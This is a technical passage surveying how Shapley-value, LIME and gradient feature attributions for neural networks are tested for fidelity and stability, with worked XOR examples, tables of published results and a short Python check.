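Independent filling correctly gives x3 a Shapley value of zero when the network doesn't use it. But it can distinguish the two networks only by feeding them impossible rows, where x1 and x3 disagree. Conditional filling uses only real rows, where they agree, so it can't show which column a network uses.

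Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make the strongest argument for independent filling. In their example, the model is f = x1, and x2 always equals x1. If both are 1, conditional filling gives each feature 0.25, although x2 has no effect on the output. They argue that the question is only how a program's inputs cause its output, so it doesn't matter how the features influence each other in the outside world. To measure an input's effect, one should set it to a value and leave the other inputs as they were, which breaks the link between the columns. In their view, SHAP's approximation corrected a mistake in its definition, so researchers who tried to follow the definition more closely were making SHAP worse.

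Sundararajan and Najmi trained a model of diabetes progression that ignored seven of its ten features, yet conditional filling gave those seven non-zero Shapley values. An auditor could wrongly conclude from such a result that a model uses a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi also show that if no other row shares any of the input's exact values, matching on even one feature leaves only the input itself, and all features get equal credit. Replacing exact matching with a smooth model of the data would avoid this problem, but the result would then depend on how much smoothing the model applies.

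The first argument for conditional filling is that independent filling creates impossible rows, which cause the same trouble as in permutation importance. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminated on real inputs but behaved differently on KernelSHAP's artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditional filling in risk management because independent filling can give highly correlated features implausibly large values.

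*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) also takes a positive argument for conditional values from Jethani and colleagues. These values measure how much the model depends on the information a feature carries, whichever column that information comes from. That may be what someone wants to know if a lender removed a sensitive feature but kept close substitutes for it.

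Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they test one case for each side. In the case for being true to the model, they predicted loan defaults with a logistic regression, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from independent filling. This was almost certain to happen, because for a linear score, a feature's Shapley value under independent filling is exactly the amount by which setting that feature to its average lowers the score.

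For the data, Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional filling found more of the 40 genes than independent filling did, because it also gave credit to genes that the lasso had dropped. However, independent filling also improved when they replaced the lasso with a linear model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. A researcher who wants to find the relevant genes may therefore do better to change the model than the explanation method.

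Kumar and colleagues accept neither solution. Conditional values change when someone adds a redundant column, even if the model's predictions stay the same. In the XOR example, adding x3 moves x2 from −0.25 to −0.33 and leaves x1 and its copy with a total of −0.17. Two auditors who disagree about whether to count the copy as a feature would report different values for x2.

Janzing and colleagues have the better argument when the goal is to explain a particular trained network, for the same reason that free shuffling suits an audit. However, the values for strongly correlated features can then come mostly from inputs the network will never receive. A user can reduce this problem by treating such features as a single player, so that each background row supplies their values together.

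"Independent" has two meanings here. KernelSHAP takes all absent features from the same background row, which preserves the relationships among them. Other versions draw each absent feature separately, which creates even more unrealistic inputs. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) nevertheless rated the version with separate draws as the clearest.

Usage is still inconsistent. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent versions of TreeSHAP, SHAP's method for trees, use independent filling by default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that every paper state which kind of value it computed. The shapr package, available in R and Python, can compute conditional values for a network, but this requires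 estimating how the absent features depend on the known ones for every subset. Errors in those estimates affect the explanation even if the network is perfect.

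## Checking that an explanation matches the network

The correct attributions for a trained network are unknown, so researchers test an explanation's fidelity indirectly. In most tests, they delete or restore features in order of attribution, retrain the network without the top-ranked features, compare the explanation with a rule known in advance, or scramble the network's weights to see whether the explanation changes. With LIME, they can also measure how well the surrogate approximates the network.

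### Deleting and inserting features

The deletion test has four steps for each input:

1. Rank the features from the highest attribution to the lowest.
2. Replace the top feature with a baseline value, such as zero or the feature's mean, and record the network's output for the original class.
3. Do the same with the next feature, and continue until none of the original values remain.
4. Compute the area under the curve of outputs. A small area means that the output fell early, which counts in the explanation's favour.

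The insertion test starts from an input made only of baseline values and restores the features in the same order, so a larger area is better. Neither area means much without a control, usually a random order. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) reports a case in which SHAP's average insertion score was worse than that of a random ranking.

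The baseline value can determine the result. In the XOR network, suppose x1 is on and x2 is off, so the output is 1. The table shows the output before any deletion, after one deletion, and after both.

| Value used for deletion | Outputs if x1 goes first | Outputs if x2 goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 1 |

SHAP gives all the credit to x1 when the background is (0, 0) and to x2 when it is (1, 1). Each explanation is correct for its own background, but it passes only the deletion test that uses that background and fails the other.

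The last row replaces both features with their mean, which gives the network an input unlike its training data. This should remove all the information, but the output returns to 1. The alternative XOR network introduced at the start would output 0 for the same input, so the result reflects only how each network happens to extrapolate.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same sensitivity in a large image classifier. They ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, and changing only the replacement pixels changed the ranking of the methods.

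They also prove this for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so the gradient times the input gives the best order. Adding random noise changes the output by an amount that depends only on the weight, so the plain gradient gives the best order. If one feature has a weight of 2 and a value of 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 10, setting them to zero changes the output by 0.2 and 5 respectively. Adding noise that averages 0.5 changes it by 1 and 0.25.

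The insertion test gave a much steadier ranking of methods than the deletion test, but worryingly, this was because 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. The test starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so a method can score well by quickly turning a strange image into a familiar one. In the deletion test, 80% of the score came from images that were still fairly familiar.

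Picard and colleagues tried several existing replacements, but none both removed the information and kept the images familiar. With most of them, the network confidently predicted some class even when nothing of the original image was left. They instead generate a replacement image for each network that leaves its last hidden layer close to zero, which improves the trade-off.

In *On the explainability of max-plus neural networks*, Enaieh, Fercoq and García Pedrero (2026) trained a small MLP with 26 hidden units to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, and adjusted its confidence to average 0.8. They then turned pixels grey in order of importance and averaged the probability of the predicted class. They call this average "fidelity", although lower values are better and 0.8 would mean that the explanation was useless.

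SHAP scored 0.504 and integrated gradients 0.402. With two classes, a score of 0.5 means the network rates both as equally likely, as it should once the evidence is removed. An average below 0.5 means it often rated the other class as more likely, so the grey pixels probably acted as evidence themselves. The lower score therefore doesn't show that integrated gradients found the more important pixels.

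### A fidelity score that runs backwards

Ralinirina, Ralaivao and colleagues (2026), in *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI*, audited SHAP and LIME on data about malnutrition in Madagascar, with 83 features and 253 records. Their models included a network with three hidden layers of 64 units and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees. They replaced the k top-ranked features with their means and calculated (leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero)

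F_k = 1 − |f(x) − f(x with the top k features replaced)| / |f(x)|

If the replacement leaves the output unchanged, F_k is 1, so a high score means that the features in the explanation have little effect on the output. The paper gives the opposite interpretation, that a high score is a sign that the features matter.

| Model and method | Top 3 replaced | Top 10 | Top 41 | Top 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
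| Network, SHAP | 0.839 | 0.734 | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Network, LIME | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.773 | 0.734 |
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| XGBoost, LIME | 0.622 | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.620 |

In a test by Ralinirina and colleagues, replacing LIME's top three features changed the network's output by only 1.6% on average, while replacing SHAP's top three changed it by 16.1%. By the paper's own formula, SHAP found the more influential features, but Ralinirina and colleagues take LIME's fidelity score of 0.984 as evidence that its top three are important. The mistake carries over into their "Trust Score", the average of fidelity and stability, which puts LIME ahead of SHAP for this network by 0.812 to 0.729. If we reverse the fidelity score, SHAP leads by 0.465 to 0.427.

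The test of each ranking is how early the network's output moves as features are replaced in that order. The network's falling scores alone don't show that either ranking is good, because replacing more features usually moves the output further whatever the order.

Replacing the top three features changed XGBoost's output by 38%, and replacing 79 more made almost no difference. Ralinirina and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that the output shifts by about the same fraction whichever features they remove. But XGBoost may have relied on a few features that both methods found. Replacing features in random order would have helped to settle this. If three random features also changed the output by 38%, the score would be uninformative, but if they barely changed it, both explanations would have passed the test. The audit had no such control and covered only 30 predictions.

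### Retraining after removal

If the output drops after a deletion, the network may have lost useful information or may just be reacting to a strange input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate the two by retraining. (This is Sara Hooker, not the Giles Hooker who studied permutation importance.) Their test is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

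1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace a fixed share of the top-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered training images, and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat for larger shares and for a random ranking.

An explanation method passes if accuracy falls faster than with a random ranking. Retraining greatly affects accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5% when Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels, but networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore occurred because the network had not been trained on images like these.

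They also tried the worst possible ranking on artificial data with 16 features, only four of them informative. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, even while they were removing useless features, but with retraining it held until they had removed all 12.

On three image datasets, gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a variant of the gradient that blocks negative signals) did no better than the random ranking. Two methods that compute gradients on noisy copies of the image did far better. One averages the squared gradients over the copies, and the other measures the variance of the gradients. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar failure on small photographs. When pixels were removed in the order given by DeepSHAP or integrated gradients, retrained networks kept their accuracy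 until 70% of the pixels were gone.

ROAR can give a correct explanation a bad score, so these results are less damning than they look. As with leave-one-covariate-out, the retrained network may rely on a copy of the removed feature that the original network did not use. Neighbouring pixels often carry much the same information, so a method that picks scattered pixels can score badly even if the original network relied on exactly those pixels.

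ROAR can also give a good score to an explanation that contains no information about the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed 90% of the area of bird photographs in two ways that did not use the network. When they removed random pixels, retrained networks reached 62% accuracy. When they removed one random rectangle, accuracy was 5%, so ROAR would score the rectangle as a far better explanation than the random pixels.

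They then blurred the heatmaps of several explanation methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Under ROAD, a variant meant to reduce such problems, it improved the score in 78 of 81. Smoothness may therefore explain part of Grad-CAM's good results in these tests. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that smoothing its own method's heatmaps brought their score level with Grad-CAM's.

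### Comparing the explanation with a known rule

Another approach is to create data from a known rule, train a network on it and check whether the explanation recovers the rule. The explanation passes if the relevant features get high attributions and the others get values near zero. This test has a known right answer, unlike deletion scores, which *XAI-Units* (2025) describes as only a rough guide to how methods compare.

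Tests that score explanations against a known right answer usually take that answer from the data instead of the network. For example, an explanation that assigns zero importance to both XOR inputs is faithful to a linear model that always outputs 0.5, but a test that treats the XOR rule as the truth would mark it wrong. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) lists this as a main limitation of existing tests for tabular data.

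*AGOP-IxG* (2026) trains MLPs with four hidden layers on 5,000 artificial examples with 20 features, then scores SHAP and LIME against attributions calculated from the formula that generated the data. If a network learned the formula imperfectly, the score combines the network's error with the explanation's error. Checking first that the network is accurate can reduce this problem, but accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't show how the network behaves on the altered inputs that SHAP and LIME create.

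Writing the network by hand, as in the XOR example, is safer because the rule it computes is then known for certain. This is how DeepSHAP's error at (1, 0) was found. But even a handwritten network has no single correct attribution. At (1, 1), the gradient, SHAP with four background pairs and integrated gradients all give different values. A test that treated any one of them as the truth would fail the other two methods only because they measure different things.

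People disagree less about features that the network never uses. A practitioner can add a column of random numbers to the data and wrap the prediction function so that it drops the column before calling the network. LIME and SHAP with independent filling should both give the column an attribution near zero. Any difference from zero is sampling noise, and a real feature's attribution may also be noise if it is no larger than that. This gives a useful lower limit, but it can't confirm that the large attributions are right.

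### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed that an explanation of a trained network should change if what the network learned is destroyed. The main test replaces the weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and compares the new explanation with the original after each step. A second test compares explanations of the same inputs from a network trained on the real labels and one trained on shuffled labels. An explanation method passes if the explanations differ substantially.

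Gradients and Grad-CAM passed a test that randomizes the network's weights. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed, since their heatmaps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. These heatmaps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without using a trained network.

Adebayo and colleagues got different results for integrated gradients depending on how they measured the change in its heatmaps after randomising a network's weights. For an MLP that classified handwritten digits, the heatmaps still showed the shape of the original image, and the ranking of pixels by the absolute size of their attributions stayed similar. But when the ranking took signs into account, its correlation with the original ranking fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

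The XOR network shows how this can happen. At (1, 0), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients give x2 a value of 0 whatever the weights are, because x2 doesn't differ from its baseline. Ranking by size therefore puts x1 first for almost any random network, even though all of those explanations may be correct. The black background of a digit image has the same effect. If a method fails this test, users should check the signs and sizes of the values before rejecting it.

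Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because the explanation only has to change when the network is randomised. A gradient explanation with every sign reversed would pass just as easily. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that DeepLift SHAP, a form of DeepSHAP, also responds to randomisation, but the method's errors on the XOR network show that an explanation can pass and still be wrong. KernelSHAP and LIME use only the network's outputs, so their values will nearly always change when the outputs do. The test is most useful for methods that modify the gradients.

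### A surrogate can be consistent and wrong

A tester can compare the predictions of LIME's surrogate with the network's, as ELI5's scores do for text. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* makes this comparison for MLPs with three hidden layers of 100 units. It introduces HF-LIME, which draws samples close to the input and fits a surrogate made of joined linear pieces. LEMON, an earlier method, draws the same kind of samples but fits a linear surrogate. The table gives the root mean squared error in the predicted probability at LIME's default kernel width.

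| Dataset | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 0.499 | 0.273 | 0.202 |
| Diabetes | 0.242 | 0.145 | 0.139 |
| Breast cancer | 0.985 | 0.228 | 0.287 |
| Credit | 0.650 | 0.321 | 0.308 |
| Liver | 0.471 | 0.297 | 0.269 |

LIME's error exceeded 0.5 on two of the five datasets, which is worse than a surrogate that always predicted 0.5 could do, since probabilities lie between 0 and 1. HF-LIME had the lowest error on four datasets, but in every case most of the improvement came from switching from LIME to LEMON, so the choice of samples mattered more than the shape of the surrogate. The comparison favours LEMON and HF-LIME because they were fitted on samples from the same kind of neighbourhood as the test samples.

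A narrower kernel usually reduces the surrogate's error. For the credit network, LIME's error is only 0.032 at a kernel width of 0.1, but it may be small just because the network's output hardly varies so close to the input. R² accounts for this by comparing the surrogate's error with the variation in the output.

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, measured R² for a network with four hidden layers. They also measured stability as the similarity between explanations from repeated runs, where 1 means that the coefficients always have the same proportions. These are the results for California Housing, a dataset of house prices:

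| Method | R² | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME, with a linear surrogate | 0.297 | 0.999 |
| DLIME, with a linear surrogate and no random sampling | 0.260 | 1.000 |
| LIME with a decision tree | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| LIME with a neural decision tree | 0.960 | 0.973 |

The linear surrogate gave almost the same explanation every time, but it accounted for less than a third of the variation in the network's output. With enough samples, fitting a straight line to a curve gives a similar slope each time, however badly the line fits. On the XOR network, ordinary LIME at its default width also gives almost the same badly fitting surrogate on every run. DLIME fits its surrogate to a fixed group of real examples, so it is perfectly repeatable but fits slightly worse.

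The neural decision tree, a tree with gradual instead of sharp splits, has the best fit here but is harder to read than a list of coefficients. It doesn't always fit best. On another housing dataset, from Ames, the linear surrogate reached an R² of 0.865, against 0.713 for the neural decision tree and 0.506 for the ordinary tree. The linear surrogate also reached 0.886 on the diabetes data, but in a separate test with increasingly deep MLPs, its R² often fell below 0.2 once the network had three or more hidden layers. A user therefore can't infer the fit from the choice of method or from a stable result, and has to measure it for the network being explained.

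### Why fidelity measures disagree

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a toy example in which a different explanation scores best on each of three faithfulness measures. A model with four features, all on, gives a score of 20. Switching off one feature at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1.

| Attributions of the four features | Average squared error in predicting the single drops | Score with only the top two features kept | Score with the top two removed |
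|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 1 | 6 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **7** | 5 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 6 | **1** |

Infidelity compares the attributions with the actual changes in the output. Sufficiency checks whether the chosen features can produce the output by themselves, and comprehensiveness checks whether the output drops sharply without them. Bold marks the best result in each column.

The measures disagree because the features interact. Switching off feature 3 alone lowers the score by 2, and switching off feature 4 alone lowers it by 1, but switching off both lowers it by 19. The first explanation correctly predicts the separate effects, so it ranks these features last. The third ranks them first, which is right if the aim is to find the pair that most affects the score.

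Such disagreements are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular measures correlated only weakly, so that the best method by one measure was often the worst by another. It recommends using several measures and reporting where they conflict. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures conflict mostly because they test different claims about the model, not because of measurement error. They think the choice of which claim to test should depend on how the explanation will be used.

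Choosing a measure to suit the user's question seems a better starting point than averaging several, since an average of measures of different properties has no clear meaning. Infidelity fits if the user wants to know how the output would respond to changes in single features, while sufficiency fits if they want a short list of features that is enough to produce the prediction. The values used to replace features should also match the comparison in the explanation. For example, if a SHAP explanation is relative to typical examples, the replacements should come from the same background data.

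### A minimum check

*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) uses a test that takes little enough computation for routine work. It changes the top-ranked and bottom-ranked features by the same amount and counts how often the top one moves the prediction more. For tabular data, a practitioner can run a similar test by replacing features with values from background rows, and add a random control. In the code below, `f` returns one output per row, `x` is the input, `a` holds its attributions, `background` is an array of real examples, and `k` is the number of features to replace.

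```
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)

def shift(cols):
    rows = np.tile(x, (len, 1)).astype(float)
    rows[:, cols] = background[:, cols]
    return np.abs(f(rows) - f(x[None, :])).mean()

order = np.argsort(-np.abs(a))
top = shift(order[:k])
bottom = shift(order[-k:])
chance = np.mean([shift(rng.choice(len(x), k, replace=False))
                  for _ in range(20)])
```

This check should be run on about 100 held-out inputs, with k set to the number of features that readers will see. On average, `top` should be clearly larger than `chance`, and `bottom` clearly smaller. Reporting the share of inputs for which `top` is larger than `chance` is also useful, since a good average can hide many failures. If `top` is no larger than `chance`, the ranking shouldn't be presented as a list of the features that mattered.

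The replacement values may not fit the features left unchanged, which gives the network unfamiliar inputs. Repeating the check using only the background rows most similar to `x` can help show whether those inputs are causing the result. For LIME, it is also useful to report R² on new samples close to the input, next to the error of a constant guess. For a method that uses gradients, another check is to rerun the explanation after randomising the network's weights.

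The check can flag Shapley values even when they are correct. For XOR at (1, 1) with (0, 0) as background, SHAP gives both inputs a value of zero. Replacing either input with its background value still changes the output by 1, so the zeros don't mean that the inputs had no effect.

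## Checking that an explanation stays the same when repeated

An explanation can pass a fidelity check and still feature different inputs when someone runs the method again. Hwang and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant whom a neural network rated a bad credit risk with a probability of 0.94. One SHAP run ranked the credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest. Another run, with the same network and applicant, ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest.

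Random sampling caused that change. An explanation can also change when the input changes slightly, a feature is encoded differently, the model is retrained, or the analyst switches to another method. Each of these needs its own test, since an analyst who changes two things at once can't tell which one affected the explanation.

| What changes | What to keep the same | Test | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
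| Random sampling | Network, input and settings | Rerun with several random seeds | How often the top features change, and the range of each value |
| The input, slightly | Network, settings and seed | Explain nearby inputs with almost the same output | Largest change in the attributions per unit of change in the input |
| A feature's encoding | Network, examples and seed | Explain the original and re-encoded values | Change in the attribution, compared with the change between plain reruns |
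| The trained network | Training data, design and explanation settings | Retrain with several seeds | Top-k overlap and rank correlation between equally accurate networks |
| The method | Network, input, output and baseline | Run both methods with enough samples | Top-k overlap, and agreement on signs and ranks |

### Distance, overlap and rank

Suppose two runs give four features the attributions a = (0.30, 0.11, 0.10, 0.09) and b = (0.30, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11). Three common measures compare them:

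- Distance, √Σ(a_i − b_i)², is 0.028, which is small next to the largest attribution.
- Top-k Jaccard distance is 1 minus the number of features in both top-k lists divided by the number in either. The top two are features 1 and 2 in one run and 1 and 4 in the other, so the result is 1 − 1/3 = 0.67.
- Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is only 0.2, because features 2 and 4 have swapped places.

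The distance between two explanations can also be large when their rankings are the same, for instance if every attribution doubles. The best measure depends on whether readers will use the sizes of the attributions or only their order. Rank-biased overlap is a compromise for ranked lists that averages the overlap of the top one, top two, top three and so on, with more weight on the shorter lists.

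### Rerunning the same explanation

In the XOR network, sampling can change which input ranks first. At (1, 1), a background row of (0, 1) gives x1 a SHAP value of −1 and x2 a value of 0. A row of (1, 0) does the reverse, and the other two rows give both inputs 0. The SHAP value of x1 is therefore the negative of the share of (0, 1) rows in the background. With 100 random rows, this share usually falls between 0.16 and 0.34, around the correct 0.25. Because the two inputs matter equally, chance decides which ranks first, and two runs rank different inputs first nearly half the time.

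Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens on four real tabular datasets with five kinds of model, including MLPs and a transformer designed for tables. For each test input, they ran SHAP five times on the same trained model, drawing a new sample of 100 background rows each time, and compared all ten pairs of runs. The table shows the results for the transformer with KernelSHAP on three of the datasets.

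| Dataset | Test inputs | Run pairs with different leading features | Inputs whose leading feature changed at least once | Run pairs with different top-three sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 8.1% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 11.4% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 67.7% | 49% |

On the fourth dataset, ACS Income, the top three features differed in 24% of run pairs. The feature with the largest average attribution came first in about 96% of runs on the two small datasets, but in only 70% on Give Me Some Credit, which concerns serious late payment. Sampling feature subsets can't explain the difference, because that dataset has ten features and the budget was large enough to use all 1,024 subsets. Hwang and colleagues suggest that many features had attributions of similar size, as in the XOR example, but they did not measure the gaps within individual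 explanations.

With the usual distance measure, the share of run pairs above the alarm threshold rounded to 0% for every dataset and model. However, the distance and top-three thresholds were not equally strict. Replacing a single feature was enough to exceed the top-three threshold. The distance threshold was calculated from random lists whose absolute attributions add up to 0.4, which gives about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used the full background. The difference between 0% and 49% is therefore partly a result of how the thresholds were set, but the 42.9% is a simple count that does not depend on a threshold.

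An explanation can be unstable even when the prediction is confident. Explanations generally varied more for uncertain predictions, but for several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, they varied more for confident ones. Having many features does not ensure stability either, since the MLP's top feature differed in 38% of run pairs on a heart dataset with 278 features.

Using more background rows makes the explanations more consistent between runs. On Give Me Some Credit, the transformer's top three features differed in 49% of run pairs with 100 rows and 19% with 1,600. On Diabetes, using all 313 training rows removed practically all of the variation. On German Credit, the neural networks' top three still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of run pairs with the full background. That dataset has 16 features, which form 65,536 subsets, and SHAP sampled only 1,024 of them.

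Summarising the background with cluster centres made repeated runs agree closely, but moved their explanations further from those computed with the full background. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from the full-background result in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres and 6% with random rows. The neural networks' explanations also moved away, but some of the networks' outputs differed between the compared runs, so the tree gives a clearer comparison. Like LIME's stable but badly fitting surrogates, these explanations were repeatable without being right for the intended question. A method that selects real rows to represent the data stayed closer to the full-background result, but the transformer's top feature still differed in 32% of run pairs.

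### Changing the input slightly

Concern about stability goes back at least to Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, who argued that similar inputs should get similar explanations. For an input x with explanation e(x), they look for the nearby input x′ that maximises

L(x) = ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where ‖ ‖ is the length of a list of numbers, as in the distance above. No value of L is good or bad in itself, so they use it to compare methods. The ratio can also magnify sampling noise, because it divides by a small number. With LIME or KernelSHAP, the tester should keep the random seed fixed or first measure how much the explanation changes when x stays the same.

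In one test, LIME and SHAP gave stable explanations for a linear classifier but not for a small neural network. In a photograph of a dog, a change that people could hardly see moved the probability of "bull mastiff" only from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the gradient heatmap looked very different. On handwritten digits, the explanations from all the methods changed noticeably, LIME's most of all. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018), by the same researchers, describes training models to give stable explanations and reports that most existing methods are unstable even when the model itself is not.

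One reply is that an explanation should change if the network's behaviour does. The XOR network outputs 0.99 at both (0.5, 0.49) and (0.5, 0.51). Between the two points, the second hidden unit switches on, which changes the slope for each input from +1 to −1. L is about 141 for the gradient, although both gradients are exactly right. For integrated gradients from (0, 0), L is only about 0.7, because the method averages slopes along the whole line. *ExSum* (2022) makes the same point with a decision tree that first splits on one feature. Inputs with values of 2.99 and 3.01 for that feature can go down different branches, which use different features, so their correct explanations must differ.

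Almost equal outputs therefore don't prove that the network is using its inputs in the same way. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) argues that testers should choose inputs that are similar in terms of what the model has learned, not just in appearance. Testers can also run the fidelity test from the previous section on both inputs. If each explanation passes for its own input and fails for the other, the network is probably using the two inputs differently.

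Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola accept part of this objection. Someone debugging a network may want to see every influence, including reactions to background noise. Someone trying to understand the process behind the data needs the influences that persist across nearby inputs, so the explanation may need to be more stable than the network. Averaging explanations over nearby inputs can provide this stability, but the result then describes a neighbourhood instead of a single point. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Yeh and colleagues proved that such smoothing can improve stability without increasing the explanation's error in predicting changes to the output, under certain conditions.

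Sensitivity to small changes also creates a security problem. A ReLU network's gradient can jump where two of its linear pieces meet, even though the output barely changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes attacks that use these jumps to make an image's heatmap very different while keeping the prediction almost the same.

### Changing how a feature is encoded

Analysts often group ages into ranges or merge rare categories before training. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how this affects SHAP explanations of XGBoost models of income and health insurance. In one experiment, they grouped ages and retrained the income model, so both the encoding and the model changed. Age sometimes moved by as many as 20 places in SHAP's feature ranking.

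Hwang and colleagues also kept the model fixed and changed only the values that SHAP received. In one case, replacing a person's age with a typical age for its range moved age from first to fifth in SHAP's ranking of features. A company could use this to hide a model's reliance on age from an auditor. The researchers searched for the age ranges that hid it best. At least 88% of the explanations still added up to the original predicted class, so checking the totals would often miss the manipulation.

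*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) tested how binning ages affects SHAP and LIME explanations of a random forest trained on census data. Random sampling can also change an attribution, so Patel first measured how much attributions varied between reruns with nothing changed. Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin, without retraining the model, using 3, 5 or 10 bins with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people. SHAP and LIME explained the model's predictions for the same 120 people under every binning.

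Each of the six binnings changed age's SHAP value more than rerunning SHAP did, by a factor of 2.4 to 59. The factor of 59 came from three equal-width bins, which changed the value by a median of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of probability. The factor is that large because reruns changed the value by only 0.00036. For LIME, only two binnings, both with three bins, changed the value more than rerunning did. Without the reruns, a reader could have mistaken LIME's sampling noise for an effect of binning.

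The binning changed the forest's predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. Depending on the binning, between 45% and 94% of people kept the same class even though their SHAP value for age changed more than it did in 95% of reruns. Feature rankings hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979, and the typical person's top three features stayed the same under every binning.

These results don't show that SHAP is unreliable. Patel proves that binning age this way is equivalent to explaining the unchanged forest for a person with the binned age, against a background with binned ages. With three equal-width bins, everyone under about 41 becomes 29.2 years old, so SHAP explains a 40-year-old as if they were 29. The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because LIME still draws its samples from the original ages. Patel's reruns seem to have used the same 40 background rows each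 time. If so, they left out the main source of variation on Give Me Some Credit, and SHAP varies more between reruns than Patel measured.

The large rank changes in the 2025 experiments don't contradict Patel's stable rankings. Those experiments include extreme cases, retrained models and bins chosen to hide age, whereas Patel reports typical changes under ordinary binning. Patel tested only one feature of one random forest, so the result may not carry over to neural networks. Either way, putting the encoding inside the prediction function is safest, because SHAP or LIME then works with the original columns. This also gives a categorical feature such as occupation one attribution instead of one for each value.

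### Retraining the network

Retraining can change an explanation because the new network works differently. At (1, 0), standard software gives x2 a gradient of +1 in the example network and −1 in the alternative XOR network, ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1). SHAP with the four pairs as background gives both networks the same values because it uses only their outputs on those pairs, which are identical. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (2021) proves more generally that two deep networks can predict the same labels everywhere and still have arbitrarily different gradients almost everywhere. In its experiments, gradients differed between networks trained with different random seeds, or on data that differed by a single example.

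*Agree to Disagree* (2021) finds similar variation with SHAP. The explanations differed between deep networks of the same design when only the random seed or the order of the training data changed, while explanations of support vector machines were very consistent. *Consistency of Feature Attribution in Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Omics* (2025) traces the variation in the networks it tested to the random starting weights and to dropout, which switches off random units during training.

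Hwang and colleagues compared this variation with sampling noise by retraining their models with five seeds while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally changed SHAP's results more than new background rows did on the two small datasets, but new background rows had the larger effect on the two large ones. A user with a few hundred examples should therefore test retraining first, and one with tens of thousands should probably start with a larger background.

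A fair test needs the same examples, method and background for every network. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) does this when comparing explanations of models trained on patients' gene data, using predictions for the same 200 patients each time. These predictions were close to 50%, so the results may not hold for clearer cases.

Changing the type of model can matter even more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares tree-based and linear models that make identical predictions and finds that they give importance to different features in more than a third of cases. More data or better tuning would not necessarily remove the difference.

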